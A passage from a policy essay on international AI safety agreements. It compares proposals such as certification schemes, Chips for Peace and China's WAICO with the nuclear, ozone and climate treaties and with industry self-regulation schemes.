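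Trager and colleagues offer the most detailed plan for enforcement. The organisation they propose would check whether a government properly supervises its AI developers, much as the UN's aviation agency audits how governments supervise airlines. Certified countries would refuse to import goods whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified countries, and would stop selling specialised chips to those countries. Trade or market restrictions on those who have not joined an agreement are called non-party measures.

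A country might have to apply these restrictions to keep its own certificate. This would partly address Barrett's problem of who will carry out a costly punishment, because a member that kept trading with an outsider would risk being expelled. But the other members would still have to be willing to expel it, even if it were a major customer.

The import ban would be difficult to apply because a customs officer cannot tell whether an uncertified model helped to design a shirt. Advanced chips are easier to control because few companies make them. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reports that Trager and colleagues suggest regulating models trained with more than 10^24 computing operations, a tenth of the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk. Better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given capability, so the organisation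 would have to keep lowering the limit. Some researchers want it revised every couple of months, which would be very fast for an international body.

Even a demanding certificate would not guarantee safety. Scholefield and colleagues cite the UK AI Security Institute's view that current tests cannot certify a model as safe. The organisation Trager proposes could establish that a country had a competent regulator, but that regulator might still approve a dangerous model.

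*Chips for Peace* proposes a coalition whose members would commit to regulating their own frontier developers, sharing the benefits of safe AI widely, and working together to stop outsiders from undercutting them. These benefits would help compensate members for the cost of regulation. Much of the coalition's power would come from the chip supply, since American companies design most of the leading AI chips, a Taiwanese company makes them and a Dutch one supplies essential machines.

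That power may not last. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, argue that technology controls have not effectively restricted the spread of AI and may weaken the countries that impose them. They wrote for the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation, and China has an obvious interest in that conclusion. But Nvidia has made a similar complaint, telling investors that its exclusion from China's data-centre market had helped rivals there to build larger networks of customers and developers, as InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026) reports. A coalition that withholds chips gives its target a reason to make its own. That may take years, and the delay could be valuable if the coalition used it to agree on safety standards.

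The Oxford framework starts with the countries that would receive help and what they need in place before they can benefit. A forum or coalition could use its tools, but these can conflict, because technology transfer may give a country the chips and skills to develop the same capabilities that non-proliferation is meant to contain.

### China's cooperation organisation

China has gone further than any of these proposals by creating an organisation. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). The agreement aims to make AI beneficial, safe and fair, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). At the launch, Xi Jinping described WAICO as an answer to the call of the Global South, and UN secretary-general António Guterres said that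 "every nation needs a seat at the table."

China offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses and seminars. It also promised to work with regional groups to set up centres for applying AI, and to give 30 countries its MAZU weather-warning system. If China divided the training places equally among about 130 developing countries, each would get fewer than 40. The weather system could do more good in a country with frequent floods and poor forecasts. None of these offers, as reported, depends on the recipient adopting a safety standard, although Xi called for greater awareness of risks and for AI to remain under human control.

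According to the Russian analyst Anna Sytnik's summary of the agreement in *Интеллектуальное большинство*, WAICO is open to every state and covers only civilian AI. Each member has one vote on its council, which tries to reach consensus and otherwise decides by a two-thirds majority. A small country would therefore have as many votes as China, whereas Altman's forum would be US-led from the start.

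Members' equal votes may not give them equal influence. Sytnik points out that the secretariat will be in Shanghai, that no rule requires its leadership to rotate between regions, and that WAICO has no permanent independent body of scientists. WAICO can accept donations from states, companies and individuals if the council approves, with no limit on the share of its funding from one donor. Members settle disputes by consultation, without compulsory arbitration. These criticisms are more persuasive because Sytnik belongs to a Russian expert council on the BRICS group of emerging economies and favours Russian participation in WAICO.

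By 12 August, WAICO had 38 founding states, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Ethiopia, but no G7 or EU member. India, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates stayed out, Bangladesh chose observer status, and Singapore was considering an invitation. The Business Times' *Waico* suggests that the organisation could shape how AI is used in much of the world without any formal authority, even though many in the West regard it as being for show.

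China was the first country to ratify the WAICO agreement, as Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026) reported on 9 November. Russia's government accepted it later that month. Клерк.ру's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* gives 26 November as the date of both Russia's decree and the agreement's entry into force, so it is unclear whether WAICO formally exists yet.

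WAICO could weaken a Western offer of AI access in exchange for safety standards by giving countries another supplier. Suppose American-led access is worth 10 to a country and the attached safety rules reduce that benefit by 6, for a net gain of 4. If China offers access worth 5 without conditions, a country that can accept both offers gains 9. If it has to choose, it takes China's offer, and the American-led group loses a member.

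Kazakhstan may be the first real test. In June it joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on AI supply chains, and it then became a founder of WAICO. Sytnik reports that Washington has drafted a warning that countries in both groups could lose their place in Pax Silica. The threat would work if American chips and models were worth much more to Kazakhstan than anything China could supply. A minimum safety standard accepted by both blocs would remove some of the advantage of choosing whichever bloc offers easier terms. The United States and China could negotiate one in the AI dialogue they announced in September.

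### The nuclear precedent

Altman cites the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a model, and O'Keefe's title recalls Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 plan to share civilian nuclear technology. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 set out the bargain that followed. The five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 could keep their weapons, but they promised not to help others build them and to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. Every other member promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections.

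In return, the treaty recognises each member's right to peaceful nuclear technology and calls for the fullest possible exchange of it. The treaty could take effect only after the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and forty other states had ratified it, which happened in 1970.

Almost every country has joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. India, Israel and Pakistan never did, and all three built nuclear weapons, though Israel has not confirmed it. Technology sharing does not fully explain why most members have not built them. Many did not want nuclear weapons, and some, such as Japan and West Germany, had American military protection.

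**Inspection.** Each member without nuclear weapons declares its nuclear material to the IAEA. Inspectors compare the country's records with their own measurements, and use seals and cameras to detect removals between visits. They look for losses large enough to make a bomb. The agency's benchmark is 8 kilograms of plutonium. This system was poor at finding undeclared sites. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme alongside its declared facilities. In 1997 the IAEA introduced the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access.

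AI inspectors could count chips and visit data centres, much as nuclear inspectors check materials and facilities. But the same chips can serve a hospital or train a dangerous model, so inspectors would also need to know what the chips had been used for. Model weights are even harder to track because a thief can copy them and leave the original in place, so nothing would be missing from the stock as it would be if plutonium were stolen.

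**Enforcement and withdrawal.** The IAEA's board can suspend assistance, ask for equipment back and report a breach to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto sanctions. A country may leave the treaty with three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. A country that has received technology leaves better equipped than when it joined, whereas in Barrett's argument a country that leaves simply becomes an outsider again.

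The suppliers have also weakened the exclusion of non-members. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Supplier countries then formed a group to coordinate their export rules, and later banned most nuclear sales to countries that did not accept inspections of all their facilities. In 2008 the group exempted India from that ban, though India had not joined the treaty. AI suppliers would be tempted to make similar exemptions if a country that was a large market or useful ally refused to adopt their standards.

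### Whether nuclear assistance spread weapons

Several statistical studies have tested whether civilian nuclear assistance made nuclear weapons programmes more likely. *Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann, 2009) analysed more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received such assistance were more likely to start a weapons programme and to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they faced security threats.

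*Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig, 2009) examined a narrower kind of help: weapon designs, bomb-grade material, and plants that could produce such material. Countries that received such help were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons. *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (Brown and Kaplow, 2014) examined the IAEA's own technical aid since the early 1970s. It found that countries were more likely to seek weapons if they had received aid related to the fuel cycle, the series of steps for making and reprocessing reactor fuel.

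However, Miller (2017) found in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* that countries with nuclear energy programmes were not significantly more likely to seek or acquire nuclear weapons. Miller accepts that these programmes make countries technically more capable of building a bomb, but argues that they also make secret weapons work easier to detect. They also give countries more to lose from sanctions, he argues, because many programmes depend on foreign fuel and equipment.

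The treaty itself may also have helped. Fuhrmann and Lupu (2016), in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?*, tried to adjust for the fact that countries with little interest in nuclear weapons are more likely to join, and still found that members were less likely to pursue them.

These results can all be true, because a treaty can reduce the demand for weapons while some of the help that comes with it makes them easier to build. None of the studies could assign assistance at random, and a government that already wants a bomb has a reason to ask for a reactor. Only ten countries have built nuclear weapons, so reclassifying a few cases could change the estimates.

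For AI, the studies support sharing finished services more than sharing the means to produce them. A country learns little about training frontier models from using a hosted medical assistant. A large cluster of chips, with engineers who know how to use it, is closer to a nuclear fuel-cycle plant. The nuclear comparison is imperfect because a general-purpose model can itself be dangerous, whereas electricity from a reactor cannot be turned into a bomb.

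### Taking access back

Miller's argument depends on countries needing continued supplies. In an AI bargain, that need varies with the form of access.

| Form of access | How a supplier can end it | What the recipient keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Model on the developer's servers | Close accounts or block the country | Work already done with the model, and perhaps answers it can use to train its own |
| Chips in the recipient's country | Stop new shipments, parts and software updates | Working chips, which gradually fall behind newer ones |
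| Published weights | It cannot, though it can withhold later models | A full copy, which others can duplicate |

Suppose access is worth 10 a year to a country and complying with the safety standards costs 4. If the model runs on the developer's servers, a country that breaks the standards loses 10 and saves 4, so it has good reason to comply. If it already has the weights, it loses only the extra value of the next model. If that is 3 a year, breaking the standards leaves the country 1 better off.

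When the benefit is a supply of chips, whether a government gains by breaking the standards depends on how far ahead it looks. Suppose its chips are worth 10 a year while new shipments continue, but 10, 7, 4 and 1 in the four years after shipments stop. If breaking the standards ends the shipments but saves the government 4 a year, it saves 12 and loses 9 over three years, but saves 16 and loses 18 over four. A government that faces an election in two years may therefore break a promise that one expecting to stay in office longer would keep.

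Hosted access gives the supplier the most control, but that makes it less attractive to the recipient. In June 2026 foreign customers lost Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of a dispute between Anthropic and the US government in which the customers had no part. If a country sees a 60 per cent chance each year of losing access through no fault of its own, access worth 10 has an expected value of 4, no more than the cost of compliance. The country may then do better to buy chips, use published weights or turn to another supplier.

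Engineers could make chips easier to take back by designing them to stop working unless the supplier renews a licence. Buyers would then worry, as they do with hosted models, that the supplier could cut off their access. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected tracking and remote shutdown features in one of its chips. Nvidia denied that the chip had such features.

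A supplier could reassure recipients by giving up some of its control. It could let an independent panel decide whether a country had broken the standards, and guarantee access to older models while the panel considered the case. It could also deposit money with a third party, which would pay the recipient if the supplier cut off access without cause. Like Tabarrok's refund bonus, the deposit would cost little if everyone kept their word. It would protect recipients much less if the supplier were so far ahead in AI that it could afford to lose the money and no longer needed anyone's cooperation.

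## The ozone and climate treaties

Governments have twice faced the free-rider problem on a global scale, both times over gases that damage the atmosphere. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 committed them to cut the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer and to restrict trade with countries that did not join. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 and the Paris Agreement of 2015 cover greenhouse gases, and neither restricts trade with non-members.

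The most important ozone-depleting chemicals were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers put in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. CFCs release chlorine high in the atmosphere, where it destroys the ozone that blocks ultraviolet light. More ultraviolet light at ground level causes more skin cancer. The original Montreal Protocol required industrial countries to freeze their CFC consumption at 1986 levels from 1989 and halve it from 1998. Members later agreed that industrial countries would end almost all CFC consumption by 1996 and developing countries would do so by 2010.

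### Eleven countries and two thirds of consumption

According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 16*, the Montreal Protocol would take effect on 1 January 1989 if at least eleven states or regional organisations had ratified it by then and together accounted for at least two thirds of estimated 1986 world consumption of the controlled chemicals. If either condition was still unmet on that date, the protocol would take effect 90 days after both were met.

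Eleven ratifications were easy to get, but the consumption rule meant the treaty could not take effect without most of the big users. By the deadline, 29 countries and the European Community had ratified it. Together they accounted for about 82 per cent of consumption, roughly 15 percentage points more than necessary, so no small user could have delayed the treaty by demanding concessions.

### Trade with outsiders

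A year after the treaty took effect, members had to stop importing CFCs from countries that had not joined. The original text also discouraged exports to those countries. It defined a country's consumption as production plus imports minus exports, but from 1993 members would no longer be able to subtract exports to non-members. A country that made 100 tonnes and exported 20 to a non-member would therefore count as consuming 100 tonnes instead of 80. In 1990 members replaced this rule with a complete ban on such exports, which would also start in 1993.

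The ban also covered some products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. Members considered extending it to goods that were made with CFCs but did not contain them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFCs, and decided that this was impractical. The import ban that Trager and colleagues propose for AI has the same weakness.

Members could exempt a non-member from the trade ban if it proved it was following the same limits. This made the ban easier to defend as an environmental measure, since a country that met the limits could keep its trade without signing.

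The effect of the Montreal Protocol's trade ban is hard to measure, because a ban is seldom applied if the threat of it persuades countries to join. South Korea, which exported cars and refrigerators, joined in 1992, and accounts of the treaty often credit the ban. The timing fits Barrett's observation about trade restrictions, since once most of the large markets had joined, an outsider had few other places to buy CFCs or sell products containing them.

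### Paying developing countries to take part

Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of CFCs per person a year could delay each control by ten years. This made joining easier but still allowed large amounts of CFC use. China had about 1.1 billion people, so it could have used around 330,000 tonnes a year and stayed below the limit. That was nearly a third of world use in 1986.

China and India refused to join the Montreal Protocol without financial help. In 1990 members agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries the extra cost of switching to substitutes. For example, the fund can pay for new equipment that a refrigerator factory needs only because of the switch. Donors promised $160 million for the first three years and up to $80 million more if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

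The 1990 amendment made the promises depend on each other in a second way by recognising that developing countries could meet their obligations only if the money and technology arrived. A country that received too little could notify the other members, who then had to consider its complaint before starting non-compliance proceedings against it. Donors and recipients have equal numbers of seats on the fund's executive committee. A recipient therefore has more protection than a country that depends on an AI supplier's goodwill.

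By June 2026 the fund had approved 10,584 projects in 144 countries, and 86 per cent of them were complete, according to the Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change*. The fund estimates that developing countries avoided greenhouse gas emissions equivalent to 51.1 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide between 1995 and 2021, at a cost of $0.07 a tonne, which implies spending of about $3.6 billion. The cost per tonne is so low partly because one tonne of CFCs warms the planet as much as thousands of tonnes of carbon dioxide. The estimate also counts all the emissions these countries avoided, some of which they would probably have avoided without the fund.

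Every UN member state has joined the Montreal Protocol, and countries have phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat. Scientists expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

The treaty has since expanded to address climate change. Many manufacturers replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not deplete the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. In the 2016 Kigali Amendment, countries agreed to cut HFC consumption by 80 per cent by 2047, which could prevent up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100, as KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) reports.

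Money is tighter for this second task. In November 2026 members agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, including $335 million unspent from earlier years. The previous three-year package was a record $965 million. allAfrica's *Rwanda* reports that the treaty's own expert panel had estimated a need of between $1.230 billion and $1.692 billion, so the new package covers 41 to 57 per cent of it. The Ozone Secretariat calls the support adequate. If it proves inadequate, the treaty already sets out what developing countries can do.

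### The CFC-11 that nobody reported

CFC-11 was one of the main chemicals in insulating foam, and its production should have ended worldwide in 2010. In 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported that its concentration in the air was falling only about half as fast as before 2012. The most likely explanation was that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, although countries were reporting almost no production.

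The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then contacted Chinese foam companies, and several admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper and worked better. In 2019 a second scientific team used measurements from South Korea and Japan, together with models of the wind, to trace an increase in CFC-11 emissions of about 7,000 tonnes a year to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This explained at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise.

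China inspected factories and destroyed illegal production equipment. By 2019, emissions from the region had fallen back to about their pre-2013 level, and global emissions had also dropped sharply. The scientists expected the ozone layer's recovery to be delayed only slightly if emissions stayed low.

The cheating in this case was detectable because anyone with the right instruments can sample the air without a government's permission, and there happened to be monitoring stations downwind of the factories. Even so, it took about six years to find the source. If an AI developer secretly skipped a safety test, there would be nothing in the air to measure, so outsiders would have to rely on inspections, whistleblowers or records of how the developer used its chips.

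The ozone treaty still has gaps in its monitoring. Atmospheric measurements of HFC-23, a by-product of making another refrigerant, remain higher than countries' reports can explain. In November 2026 members encouraged one another to share measurements voluntarily, but could not agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations. The treaty's Multilateral Fund had already decided in July to pay for pilot projects on atmospheric monitoring, according to its *Landmark decisions define the 98th meeting of the Executive Committee* (2026).

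### Whether cheap substitutes did the work

A rival explanation for the treaty's success is that CFCs were easy to give up. In 1987 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that following the Montreal Protocol would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly from fewer cancer deaths. Even if no other country had taken part, the United States would have gained about $1.4 trillion for the same $21 billion. On those figures, it had no reason to free ride, just as a developer has no reason to skip a safety measure that costs it 2 and brings it 3.

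DuPont, the largest CFC producer, also supported international limits from 1986 and expected to sell the replacements. In *The Voluntary Provision of a Pure Public Good*, Murdoch and Sandler (1997) found that countries' early reductions were consistent with a model in which each country acted only in its own interest. They suggested that the treaty largely formalized cuts that governments were already prepared to make.

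But those early cuts came when governments and companies already expected regulation. DuPont had mostly stopped looking for substitutes around 1980, when new limits seemed unlikely, and resumed when they became likely again. Its customers had little reason to pay more for a substitute while CFCs were cheap and legal. The treaty probably helped create the cheap substitutes that others credit with its success.

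The substitutes also explain the behaviour of rich countries better than that of poor ones. China and India expected their use of refrigerators to grow quickly, and they joined only after being promised money. So low costs seem to have made the treaty possible, while the fund and the threat of trade restrictions helped make it universal. This is less encouraging for AI if safety turns out to be expensive, but it suggests that research into cheaper safeguards could make a later agreement easier to reach.

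### Kyoto and the Russian vote

In the Kyoto Protocol, industrial countries promised to cut their greenhouse gas emissions to an average of about 5 per cent below 1990 levels between 2008 and 2012. Developing countries had no targets. The treaty would take effect once 55 countries had ratified it, including industrial countries that together produced at least 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990.

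In 2001 President George W. Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol, partly because it set no targets for China and India. The Senate had voted 95 to 0 in 1997 against joining any climate agreement that made no such demands of developing countries. The United States could leave the cuts to other countries without losing trade. Its refusal also made it harder for the treaty to take effect, which required ratification by industrial countries responsible for at least 55 per cent of the group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. The United States accounted for 36.1 per cent, so the 55 per cent had to come from the remaining 63.9.

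| Country or group | Share of industrial countries' 1990 carbon dioxide, per cent | Most the others could reach without it or the United States |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 24.2 | 39.7 |
| Russia | 17.4 | 46.5 |
| Japan | 8.5 | 55.4 |
| All others except the United States | 13.8 | 50.1 |

The European Union and Japan both ratified in 2002, which left Russia to decide whether the Kyoto Protocol would take effect. Russia had already used its position in 2001 to get the other countries to almost double the credit it could claim for carbon absorbed by its forests. In May 2004 the European Union agreed to support Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization, and President Vladimir Putin indicated that this would help the treaty's chances. Russia ratified in November, and the protocol took effect in February 2005, more than seven years after governments adopted it.

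Russia gave up very little in return. It had promised only to keep its emissions from exceeding their 1990 level, and they had fallen by about a third after Soviet industry collapsed. It could even sell the unused part of its allowance to other countries. Because of the threshold, the treaty's supporters had to make concessions for a ratification that did not reduce any emissions.

### Canada's exit

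Canada had promised to cut its emissions to 6 per cent below the 1990 level, but by 2009 they were about 17 per cent above it. A country that missed its target had to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus a 30 per cent penalty. The penalty was weak because a country could negotiate an easier target for the next period or refuse to take part in it.

A third option was to leave, as Canada did. In December 2011 it gave a year's notice of withdrawal, which took effect sixteen days before the first period ended. Its government said that staying would have required spending about 14 billion Canadian dollars on emission allowances from abroad. Canada faced no penalty, and its exporters lost no access to foreign markets, as Barrett's work on self-enforcing agreements would predict.

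All 36 countries that took part in the Kyoto Protocol until the end of 2012 met their targets, nine of them by buying allowances. But the United States never joined and the fastest-growing economies had no targets, so global emissions rose by about 30 per cent between 1990 and 2010.

### Pledge and review under the Paris Agreement

Kyoto's negotiators bargained over each country's target, but under the Paris Agreement each government sets its own. Others examine the results without imposing penalties, a system known as pledge and review. Every five years a country must publish a new pledge, which should go further than its last. It reports on its progress every two years, outside experts review the report, and other governments may ask questions about it. A compliance committee can offer help or point out a missing report, but it may not punish anyone.

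Governments had little reason to object to targets they chose themselves, and nearly every country joined. The agreement took effect in less than a year, after it passed a threshold of 55 countries accounting for 55 per cent of global emissions.

Reviews have been slower than pledges. UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft from the climate summit in Antalya, Turkey, counts 167 parties with new pledges. The first progress reports were due by the end of 2024, but only 140 parties had submitted theirs by 17 November 2026. Experts had completed 112 reviews, and 80 parties had taken part in the questioning that follows.

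The pledges are far too small to meet the agreement's goal of keeping warming well below 2°C and trying to limit it to 1.5°C. Each year the UN Environment Programme compares countries' pledges with the cuts needed to meet that goal. If countries carried out their latest pledges in full, global emissions would fall by 11 to 15 per cent between 2025 and 2035, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). They would have to fall by 45 per cent to follow the best path still available, on which warming peaks at about 1.7 to 1.8°C and returns to 1.5°C by 2100.

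In 2025 the world emitted the equivalent of 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. The programme's summary, reposted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), puts pledged emissions for 2035 at 16 billion tonnes above the best remaining path and 6 billion above a looser path that keeps warming below 2°C. Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their annual emissions by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 others added 7.2 billion.

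Countries are not keeping even these pledges. Current policies lead to about 2.8°C of warming by 2100, compared with 2.6°C if countries fulfil their pledges, as Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) reports.

Defenders of the Paris Agreement can point out that some projections of warming made before 2015 exceeded 4°C. The Antalya draft cites the fall to 2.6°C as evidence that the agreement is working. Part of that fall must come from solar and wind power, which have grown faster than even optimistic forecasts predicted. Governments may have encouraged that growth because of their pledges, or made bigger pledges because clean energy had become cheap. These explanations are hard to separate, as with CFC substitutes.

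### The second American withdrawal

The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice without penalty. Its first withdrawal took effect in November 2020, and President Joe Biden rejoined three months later. President Donald Trump gave notice again in January 2025, and the second withdrawal took effect a year later.

In 2025 American emissions rose by 133 million tonnes, far more than any other country's, according to NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century*. Higher electricity demand and a recovery in coal power were the main causes, so the withdrawal does not explain the whole increase. Inside Climate News' *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action* describes the UN programme's 2025 report, which estimated that leaving the agreement, together with Trump's other climate policies, would add about 0.1°C to warming.

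The gap between what countries have pledged and what their policies will deliver seems to have narrowed since last year, mostly because the UN programme stopped counting the American pledge after the withdrawal. Anyone who tracks a voluntary AI pledge could similarly distort the results by averaging compliance only among the companies that still belong.

### A hundred billion dollars, two years late

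In 2009 rich countries promised to provide or raise $100 billion a year by 2020 to help developing countries reduce emissions and adapt to climate change. According to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, they provided or raised $83.3 billion in 2020, $89.6 billion in 2021 and $115.9 billion in 2022, when they passed the goal.

The $100 billion climate finance pledge did not set a share for each country, so when the total fell short, nobody could say exactly how much any government owed, and each donor could blame the others. The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund divides each funding package among donors according to the scale that the UN uses for its own budget, so although some donors still pay late, everyone can see which ones.

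The climate promise was also vague about what counted. Loans made up more than two thirds of the public money in 2022, and the total includes them at face value even though borrowers must repay them. The charity Oxfam estimated that the real value of the support that year was only $28 billion to $35 billion. An AI company could similarly inflate a benefit-sharing promise by valuing free access to its models at the full retail price.

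### What the International Court of Justice decided

In July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, gave a unanimous opinion on what states must do about climate change. The UN General Assembly had asked for it after a campaign led by Vanuatu, a Pacific island country. Several large emitters had argued that the Paris Agreement leaves the content of a pledge almost entirely to each government.

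The judges disagreed, holding that a pledge must represent the country's highest possible ambition and that the pledges together must be capable of achieving the 1.5°C goal. A government must also exercise due diligence, which means making a serious effort with the means it has. The standard is strict, but it varies with a country's wealth, past emissions and circumstances.

Reaching the target is still not a duty in itself. If a rich country promises to cut its emissions by 30 per cent and passes laws that could plausibly achieve this, it has probably met its obligation even if the cut turns out to be 25 per cent. If it makes the same promise and does nothing, it has broken the law even if a recession cuts its emissions by 30 per cent. A country that promises 5 per cent and delivers it could also be in breach, if it could clearly have done much more.

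The judges also found that customary international law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty, requires them to prevent significant harm to the climate. A government may violate this duty by failing to regulate private companies. The United States therefore still has legal obligations after leaving the Paris Agreement, and a state that suffers damage could in principle claim compensation.

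In practice, nobody can force a large emitter to comply. The opinion is advisory, and the court can decide a dispute between two states only if both have accepted its jurisdiction. The United States and China have not given it general consent to hear cases against them. A claimant would also have to show that a particular state's failure caused a particular loss. The opinion will probably have more influence in national courts, where citizens can cite it in cases against their own governments.

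A government might face a similar claim if it allowed a company to release an AI system that seriously harmed other countries, because the duty to prevent cross-border harm is older than climate law. No international court appears to have applied that duty to AI.

### Nordhaus's climate club

In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus proposed adding a trade penalty to climate policy. Members would agree on a minimum carbon price, which each could impose through a tax or tradable permits. They would charge a uniform tariff on all imports from countries outside the club. This is much simpler than calculating the carbon emitted in making each product, but harsher, because it penalises clean exports as much as dirty ones.

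Nordhaus tested the idea in a model with fifteen regions, each of which joined only if it gained. Without a tariff, no effective club was stable, and regions returned to the small cuts that suited them individually.

| Carbon price, per tonne | Result in the model |
|---|---|
| $25 | A tariff of about 2 per cent is enough for full participation |
| $50 | A tariff of about 5 per cent achieves over 90 per cent of the possible gains |
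| $100 | Even a 10 per cent tariff leaves much of the potential unused |

Keeping countries in the club quickly becomes harder as the carbon price rises, because companies make the cheapest emissions cuts first. As a rough rule, doubling the carbon price quadruples the total cost of complying, while the cost of facing the tariff stays the same. Suppose a country exports $200 billion a year to the club. A 2 per cent tariff costs it up to $4 billion, so it will join if complying costs $3 billion. If the club doubles the carbon price, complying costs about $12 billion, and only a tariff above 6 per cent will keep the country in.

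The model's biggest weakness is its assumption that outsiders do not retaliate. The United States or China could respond with tariffs of its own, and club members would then have to decide whether cleaner air was worth a trade war. The club's general tariffs would also conflict with world trade rules, which Nordhaus wanted governments to amend. In addition, the model compares clubs that already exist, whereas the first few members of a new club would bear the cost of the tariffs before their market was large enough to attract others.

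In 2022 the G7 created a body called the Climate Club, but it has no tariff and no common carbon price. The European Union has come closer to a working trade measure. Since January 2026 its border charge has applied to imports such as steel, cement and aluminium, based on the emissions from making them. Importers can deduct any carbon price already paid in the country of origin, which gives foreign governments a reason to tax carbon themselves and collect money that would otherwise go to the European Union. But the charge affects only a few industries, so it puts much less pressure on a country than a tariff on all its exports would.

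Nordhaus's numbers suggest that an AI club could enforce a modest standard with a fairly small trade penalty but would need a much larger one to enforce a demanding standard. A requirement to test models before release might be comparable to the $25 carbon price, while a year-long pause would be closer to $100 or well above it.

### The end of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance

Companies have also tried collective climate pledges. The Net-Zero Banking Alliance, which banks and the UN set up in 2021, had nearly 150 members at its peak, according to AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025). Each member promised to bring the emissions linked to its lending and investments to net zero by 2050 and to set its own interim targets. The alliance had no participation threshold. A bank that broke its promise risked losing its membership, but there was no other penalty for leaving.

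Membership brought some goodwill while governments and investors favoured climate action. After Trump won the 2024 election, it became a liability in the United States. Some American lawmakers alleged that belonging to the alliance violated antitrust law, as Reuters' *UN-backed net-zero banking alliance ceases operations* (2025) reports. The largest American banks left between early December and early January. Canadian banks followed, and HSBC, Barclays and UBS left in the summer.

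Each departure made it harder for the other banks to stay, because they had fewer allies to share the legal and political risk with and more competitors that were free to lend to oil companies. In April 2025 the members loosened their rules and stopped requiring targets in line with 1.5°C, but banks kept leaving. In October the remaining members voted to end the membership organisation. The organisation's guidance on setting targets is still public, according to Bloomberg's *Bank Climate Group Formally Winds Down After Wall Street Exodus* (2025), and any bank can use it without making a commitment.

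The pledge may not have changed much while it lasted. *Business as Usual* (Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez, 2024) compared lending by banks with and without net-zero commitments. The committed banks did not cut lending to high-emission industries more than the others did, or lend more to renewable energy projects. Most targets were for 2030 or later, so the banks might have done more with time, though they had little to lose by waiting.

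A similar alliance of asset managers suspended its work in January 2025, shortly after BlackRock, the world's largest, left. It survived by dropping its requirement that members aim for net zero by 2050. Bloomberg's *Net Zero Group for Asset Managers Walks Back Membership Goals* (2025) reports that the alliance made the change in October and said it would accommodate signatories from a wider range of markets.

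## Self-regulation in the chemical and nuclear power industries

Two industry safety schemes have lasted for decades, far longer than the banks' climate alliance. Chemical companies created Responsible Care after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984. American electricity companies created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in 1979. Both are self-regulation schemes, in which an industry sets and polices rules for its own members. INPO has a much better reputation than Responsible Care.

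### Responsible Care's codes

Responsible Care began in Canada in 1985, and the main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted it a few years later. The industry badly needed a better image. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, cite polls showing that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. People who lived more than a few miles from a plant did not distinguish one chemical company from another. Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop (2004), in *Responsible Care*, quote the head of the Canadian association complaining that a mistake by a paint company would leave the whole industry "tarred by the same brush".

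Every member of the American association had to adopt six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. The codes covered pollution, plant safety, workers' health, transport, customers' use of products, and emergency planning with local communities. They specified procedures but set no targets for results. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction" of waste without specifying an amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices.

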